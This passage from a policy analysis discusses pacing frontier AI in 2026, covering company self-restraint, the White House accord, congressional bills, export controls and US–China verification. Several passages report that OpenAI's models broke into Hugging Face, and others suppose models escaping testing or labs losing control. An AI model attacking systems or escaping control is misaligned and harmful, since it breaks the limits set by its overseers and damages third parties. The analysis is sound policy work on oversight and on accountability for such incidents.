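| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block releases and internal training | Works with outside evaluators, but decides for itself what to train and release |
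| Embedded evaluators | Outside examiners with access like an employee's | Gives a METR team such access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up | Has delayed one pretraining run and paused some releases |

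Anthropic has taken a step towards each principle, but it keeps the final decision on testing and pacing. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

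The speed limit is the cooling-off period that Jared Kaplan also endorsed. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work, but not for research that would make future models more capable. Suppose a company normally takes 120 days between frontier models, and each model helps to build the next. If the wait delayed work on the next model by its full length, a 14-day wait would make each cycle about 12% longer, and a 90-day wait would make it 75% longer. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model.

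A fixed wait has more effect as self-improvement speeds up. If AI cut the normal cycle to 10 days, a 14-day wait would more than double it, and a 90-day wait would make it ten times as long. A 90-day wait would limit a company to at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, however good its models became, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26, which is hardly a limit. The rule would also need a firm definition of "significantly more capable", or a company could make many small improvements and start using each one immediately.

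Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He opposes any weakening of tort liability, which lets people sue those who carelessly harm them, and he doesn't want a company to escape a lawsuit just because it complied with an AI safety law.

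### Criticisms of the essay

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but disputes his starting point, that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Tests and short delays make sense if careful engineering is enough. But if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a company could follow all five principles and still build one it can't control. The fifth principle would prevent this only if its thresholds were strict enough.

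Mowshowitz also objects to the "Race to the Top", Amodei's term for setting an example that other companies copy. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits this works best if Anthropic leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks influencing other companies isn't worth speeding up the field if even the best company's safety practices are far from good enough.

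Another criticism is that Anthropic waits 14 days while asking Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90. The difference is reasonable because, as Amodei points out, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose its position by waiting 90 days alone, whereas a law would make its rivals wait too. Those rivals show little sign of waiting voluntarily. Constantin reports that a day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

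Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, Parekh reports, although they had fallen below their initial price a week before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. The rise makes the delay look less like a sacrifice, though Anthropic could not have known how investors would react.

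Much of the recent criticism was about a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Politico published a leaked draft on 16 October, six weeks before Amodei's essay. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, identified several weaknesses:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, so developers would be able to choose the cheapest and least demanding one.
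- To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators.
- The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how releasing it might harm them.
- Congress would override state laws on frontier AI, and the Commerce Department could never set safety standards of its own.

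Hashim also found that the draft improved on the main bill then in Congress, including with good rules on security and ways to deal with escaped models and automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In his essay, Amodei then asked for nearly the opposite of what the draft proposed on state laws and the power to block models. Either the criticism changed the company's position or the draft never reflected Amodei's views. Either way, lawmakers have more reason to look at the next bill Anthropic sends them than at the essay, because a principle such as "testing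 and auditing" could mean strict rules or nearly useless ones.

### The White House accord

The US government's most visible agreement with the companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Musk of xAI, Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the meeting. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official name for AI, so the accord is about AI in general, not only machines far smarter than people.

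Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the companies promised four layers of oversight for frontier AI: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny. Amodei says the accord also advocated steps similar to embedding evaluators.

Nothing in the accord is legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. A company that told customers about audits it had never commissioned could get into trouble for deceiving them. But one that openly abandoned the promise, or hired a lenient auditor, would probably face nothing worse than bad publicity.

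Companies had made similar promises in July 2023, when seven of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, agreed with President Biden on voluntary safeguards. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The new accord has at least led to a deadline. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The auditors' independence and access will matter more than whether the companies meet the deadline.

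### How the government answered the staff

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the Trump administration to support international work on tools for slowing AI. The administration does not appear to have answered them directly. It has since taken several steps related to the request, but none of them grants it.

The US administration already took frontier risks more seriously than it had a year before. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a remarkable shift after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Until then, administration officials had mostly dismissed the risks and tried to override state safety laws. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. Hashim and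 colleagues write that the administration's current approach in effect requires approval before an advanced model is released.

In September, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is the closest the White House has come to the international work the staff wanted, but the hotline doesn't help anyone check whether a country has slowed down.

Officials have been hostile to slowing down AI development. Parekh recalls that after Amodei's first essay won support from rival chief executives, Washington called the idea a hoax. The Pentagon rejected the extinction warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, and in October the administration dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging". Staff have therefore got almost none of what they asked for in July, though they have got more testing and auditing, which were not among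 those requests.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The most important early bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members introduced on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk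 disclosure for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI.

By early December there were three serious proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte, though the two were still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, and a dash means they report nothing on the point.

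| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Not required, but the government can block a model | Required | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Who evaluates the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Liability | – | – | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
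| Power to limit the pace | No direct power | No direct power | Yes, including limits on the growth of capabilities |
| Start date | – | – | Emergency halting orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |

Requiring government approval to release a model is stricter than letting the government block a release, even if officials apply the same safety standard. If a regulator has the staff to examine only five models a year and companies finish ten, the other five have to wait under an approval requirement, but companies can release them unexamined if the regulator only has the power to block.

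However, a rule that applied only to release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act would address this more directly by having government evaluators test models before companies used them internally. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would find it harder to justify blocking a model.

The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to address pacing and recursive self-improvement directly. It would let CAISI hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on the inputs used to develop frontier models, which could include computing power. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim thinks would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. These powers are close to what many signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted, but they would bind only companies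 within reach of US law, and the signers had asked for something international.

The SAFE AI Act differs most from Amodei's essay on liability. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule, Hugging Face could recover its losses only by showing that OpenAI had been careless, which would require evidence about OpenAI's internal systems. Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, Hugging Face might only have to show that OpenAI's models attacked a third party without OpenAI intending it. This would give developers a strong reason to prevent accidents, but they might have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution.

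The 18-month wait is the draft's biggest weakness. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, most of its provisions would not take effect until September 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, according to Hashim's October article. If he is right, officials would have to rely on the emergency orders when a speed limit would matter most.

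Democrats will control Congress from January, so stronger bills have a better chance than they had in 2026. But a bill also needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and one Republican supporter is far too few for an override.

### Do companies want regulation?

All the leading companies want some kind of regulation, if only because a single national rule is easier to follow than fifty state ones. But they have a mixed record on supporting rules that could stop them from doing something profitable.

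Anthropic has the strongest claim to supporting regulation. It endorsed SB 53, Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state laws without federal rules to replace them, and he now wants outsiders to be able to stop his company from training a model. But Anthropic also helped to soften SB 1047, and its leaked draft would have made a model hard to block. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, rejected pre-release approval in 2025 and proposed limits on superintelligence in 2026. Its latest position may be sincere, since the Hugging Face attack gave it a good reason to reconsider. Meta opposed SB 1047 and has spent heavily to elect politicians who favour lighter rules.

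Companies tend to support regulation in principle and then try to weaken particular bills. This isn't always cynical, because bills contain mistakes and a company can sincerely want a law and still dislike the draft. But a company that objects to every strong bill has the same effect as one that opposes regulation. Publicly supporting the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act before it is clear whether they will pass would be much better evidence that a company wants regulation than another essay.

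Staff who have spoken publicly have been more consistent than the companies. They supported a binding law in 2024 and tools for a slowdown in 2026. Consistency is easier for them because they don't have to negotiate the details or answer to shareholders.

### Would regulation entrench the leading companies?

Rules that AI companies help write might protect those companies from competition, most simply by adding costs that are harder for smaller rivals to meet. If audits, evaluators and safety reports cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

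All the main proposals target advanced models, which weakens this objection. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would mostly escape the rules, and one that trains a frontier model already has to find hundreds of millions of dollars. An extra $20 million would make that harder but would rarely stop the company from competing.

Limits on progress could entrench the leading companies more than paperwork does, depending on how a regulator designs the limits. Suppose Alder's best model scores 100 on a capability index and Birch's scores 80. If each company may improve by only 10 points a year, Alder stays 20 points ahead while the rule lasts. If the regulator instead sets a ceiling of 110 for everyone, Alder soon has to stop and Birch can catch up. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the rate of growth could work like the yearly limit, while Amodei's thresholds are closer to the ceiling,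 so his proposal could erase the leading company's advantage.

A company can also protect itself by getting governments to adopt rules that are too weak. Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate, so they may turn the companies' existing practices into the legal standard. Companies would then have to change little, and they could point to the law whenever someone asked for more. If the law also overrode state rules, only Congress could strengthen it. Anthropic's leaked draft fits this pattern better than it fits an attempt to keep out newcomers, since evaluators who certify themselves would be cheap for newcomers too.

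Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that bank supervisors are effective only because serious penalties back them. By that standard, the accord and Anthropic's voluntary steps are both too weak, but a law that required embedded evaluators and punished companies for obstructing them could meet his objection. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would also be more independent than private auditors paid by the companies, though just as hard to recruit.

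## Can an agreement work if other countries and developers stay out?

A US law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not DeepSeek in China or anyone running a model they have already downloaded. Many opponents of pacing think this would make it pointless, because slowing the leaders helps only if the developers behind them can't overtake them or reach the same danger soon afterwards. Whether they are right depends on how far behind those developers are and how much of their progress comes from copying the leaders.

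### What a six-month lead can buy

Suppose the leaders would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months at their present speed. Their followers move equally fast but are six months behind, so they would reach it in month 18. If the leaders agree to halve their speed, they will reach it in month 24.

If the followers do all their own research, they still arrive in month 18. The slowdown has delayed the danger by six months, and the first developer to reach it is one that didn't sign the agreement. A stricter agreement wouldn't help, because even if the leaders stopped completely, the delay would be only as long as their six-month lead.

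Followers who copy the leaders eventually slow down too. They may use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, or they may steal a model or learn from published research. If they only ever match what the leaders could do six months earlier, they don't arrive until month 30. If half their progress comes from copying, they continue at full speed for six months, while they absorb what the leaders did before the slowdown, then drop to three-quarters speed and arrive in month 22.

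| Where followers' progress comes from | Leaders arrive | Followers arrive | Delay before anyone arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own research, and leaders don't slow down | Month 12 | Month 18 | None |
| Own research | Month 24 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Half own research, half copying | Month 24 | Month 22 | 10 months |
| Copying | Month 24 | Month 30 | 12 months |

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the copying argument to defend a slowdown by the United States alone. They argue that Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. It is hard to say how much this would slow them, because developers rarely admit to distilling a competitor's model.

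In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could give developers the time they need without giving up the US lead. He hopes for an extra year or two. In the example, leaders who are six months ahead can gain even one extra year only if the followers mostly copy them. If the followers do their own research, the leaders can slow down by at most a third before losing first place.

The second half of the objection is harder to answer. Even if the leaders stay ahead and use the time to make their own model safe, a careless follower could build an unsafe one six months later. The delay is most useful if it produces something that also protects people from other developers' models, such as repairs to vulnerable software or safety methods inexpensive enough that followers adopt them too.

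### How far behind the followers are

China's best models trail the best American ones by "several months or more", according to the think tank Brookings. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so open models trail closed ones by about the same amount. These comparisons use public models. Counting the unreleased models that worry staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would lengthen the American lead, unless Chinese companies are holding back strong models too.

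The lead may also be growing. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a follower still moving at the old speed would need a year to cover what Anthropic covers in six months. That advantage would disappear if followers automated their own research.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The 7% figure compares individual sites rather than countries, and a company can use several sites at once.

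Even 7% is enough for a large training run. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, Huawei's Horinger site could carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law, in about five weeks. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer. But a developer with 14 times as much computing power can try far more ideas before choosing what to train, do more reinforcement learning and run more AIs as researchers.

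### Chips, smuggling and better methods

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. They matter to the lead-time argument because a follower short of chips will struggle to keep up its pace while the leaders slow down. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to these chips and to the tools for making them is the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Feith (2026) told senators in June that China's best chips were falling further behind. Anthropic gains commercially when its Chinese competitors lack chips, but some of those competitors agree that they are short of them.

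CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the chip bans. In 2025, Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, also called limited computing resources the most severe problem. These statements are fairly credible because executives don't usually advertise a shortage of a vital input.

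Other Chinese companies have been more confident. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the US curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei-Led Chinese Domestic Chip Firms largely Overcome U.S. Compute Curbs*. Huawei sells those chips, so it has an obvious reason to make that claim. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for a few more years because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented, but it thinks they can train on domestic chips at extra cost. China may well have enough chips to train strong models but too few to experiment as much as American labs do.

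Production figures suggest that the shortage will last. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a stacked, very fast memory that few factories can make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory is set to rise from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying these ratios puts Nvidia's output of computing power at more than 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

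Smuggling weakens the controls, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that it had already eroded the US lead. But it would have to be enormous to change the balance between the US and China. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's entire usable supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The effect on a single company could be much greater, since 100,000 smuggled H100s would more than double the capacity of a site like Horinger.

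Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A government that sold chips on that scale while its own companies slowed down would give away much of the lead that made the slowdown possible.

Better training methods also reduce the value of a lead in chips. Liang has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a company that needed four times as much computing power as a rival could match the rival's result with the same number of chips about 15 months later. It could do so sooner if it learned the rival's methods from a paper, a former employee or theft. Controls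 therefore delay Chinese companies, and the length of the delay depends partly on how well American companies protect their secrets.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The commitments from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 are the firmest, because both governments published them. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a China–US dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

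The White House fact sheet includes the same dialogue and channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what the two countries would tell each other. For example, the published texts don't specify whether Beijing would have to notify Washington, or how soon, if a Chinese model escaped during testing and broke into an American company, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

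The talks in Shenzhen on 19 November produced much vaguer results. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is China's record of what Xi said, and it attributes no remark about AI to Trump. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on some guardrails, but Trump gave no details.

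Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made the most specific claim about Shenzhen. After returning home, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one official's account, and neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

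None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. The United States also tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new curbs could test the détente. In his November essay, Amodei supported both coordinating with China on safety and "holding the line on export controls". That combination makes sense for a country that wants to keep its lead during a slowdown, but the Chinese government could easily see it as an attempt to make China's disadvantage permanent.

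### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring in more countries. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of the largest economies in 2027 and hopes to use the position to secure a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

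The UK government's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The newspaper reports that Burnham also pointed to signs that hackers had used AI to attack the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week.

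The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so a compact could cover nearly all the countries where companies train leading models. But the group makes decisions by consensus and can't punish a member that breaks a promise. Trump's opposition to global rules makes a binding agreement unlikely, and the compact as Britain has described it contains no limit on training. Incident reports and independent checks would still be useful, because countries would need both to trust each other to keep to a limit.

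Britain plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the negotiations take a long time, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law.

### How one country could check another

Evaluators embedded in a company can inspect its models, but a government is unlikely to give a rival government's inspectors the same access. Governments would probably start by checking computing power, which leaves more physical traces than a model's loss or capability.

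Because few companies make advanced AI chips, countries could begin by recording each chip when it leaves the factory and following it to a data centre. Inspectors would then confirm that the chips were still there and use records of their activity to check that no training run had broken the limit. They could also ask a developer to repeat a randomly chosen part of a declared run and see whether the result matched.

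Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests testing randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their remote monitoring. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the operator has disabled the monitors on 1,000 of them. Inspectors who test 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one disabled monitor. If the operator has disabled the monitors on only 100 chips, the chance falls to 26%, but 100 chips can't do much training.

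A very large undeclared data centre is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, for example, relies partly on satellite images and a model of the site's cooling equipment. Anyone could have made that estimate without China's permission, but satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

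A smaller site would be easier to conceal. At Horinger's efficiency, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would draw about 21 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres, and could carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than ten months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections for hidden clusters become less effective as developers get better at spreading training over many small sites. It suggests that whistleblower programmes and supply-chain tracking of chips could still work. It also suggests that inspectors could check data centre plans for hidden rooms, a method adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the design of nuclear facilities.

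Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed verification options for three possible policy goals. They concluded that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but physical access, such as inspecting data centres, could often take their place. That makes verification more a political problem than a technical one, since inspectors can use basic tools such as cameras today if governments let them in.

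The history of arms control is somewhat encouraging. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements for years, until the early 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union settled for what they could check from a distance with satellites, seismographs and spies. Chips also resemble enriched uranium in that both are hard to make, come from few facilities and are essential to the most dangerous uses.

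The comparison with nuclear arms control fails in at least three places. First, the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a legal chatbot, while a missile silo has only one purpose. Second, a thief can copy a finished model onto a few drives, which is impossible with a warhead, and inspectors who count chips won't detect the theft. Third, better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability, while the amount of uranium a bomb needs changes little from year to year. Negotiators would therefore need to revise the limit on computing power regularly. The first US–Soviet limits on nuclear arms took two and a half years to negotiate, and some AI researchers expect recursive self-improvement sooner than that.

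### Reckless, or in both countries' interest?

Critics such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argue that pacing is reckless because a rival would benefit from it. President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. If an advantage in AI becomes a decisive military advantage, even a small chance of losing the lead could outweigh the safety gained from a few extra months. This argument is strongest against a long slowdown without verification, and much weaker against a slowdown shorter than the lead.

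In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions how much a lead is worth. He asks which capabilities the country needs to lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, nobody should assume the United States would still control it.

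Two governments that both expect to lose control of very advanced AI have a basis for a deal, because each would prefer a joint slowdown to winning the race. This is called an assurance game. Some influential people in China have expressed this fear. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, called for red lines on AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI also signed the Seoul commitments that year, and Xi called for human control at both of his autumn meetings with Trump.

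But China is behind the United States, so it would gain if the United States slowed down, whether or not Chinese leaders fear AI. Statements like Xi's are therefore weaker evidence of worry than they would be if China were ahead. The kind of limit China accepted would be better evidence. It could accept a ceiling on capability for purely competitive reasons, because a ceiling would let it catch up. A limit on the rate of progress would keep it behind, so agreeing to one would suggest that its leaders were worried. The United States has the opposite incentives, so its agreeing to a ceiling would be stronger evidence of worry than its agreeing to a limit on the rate of progress.

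The incident channel offers an earlier and easier test of each government's intentions. If a Chinese or American lab lost control of a model and its government reported this before anyone else found out, the other government would learn more from that report than from another summit.
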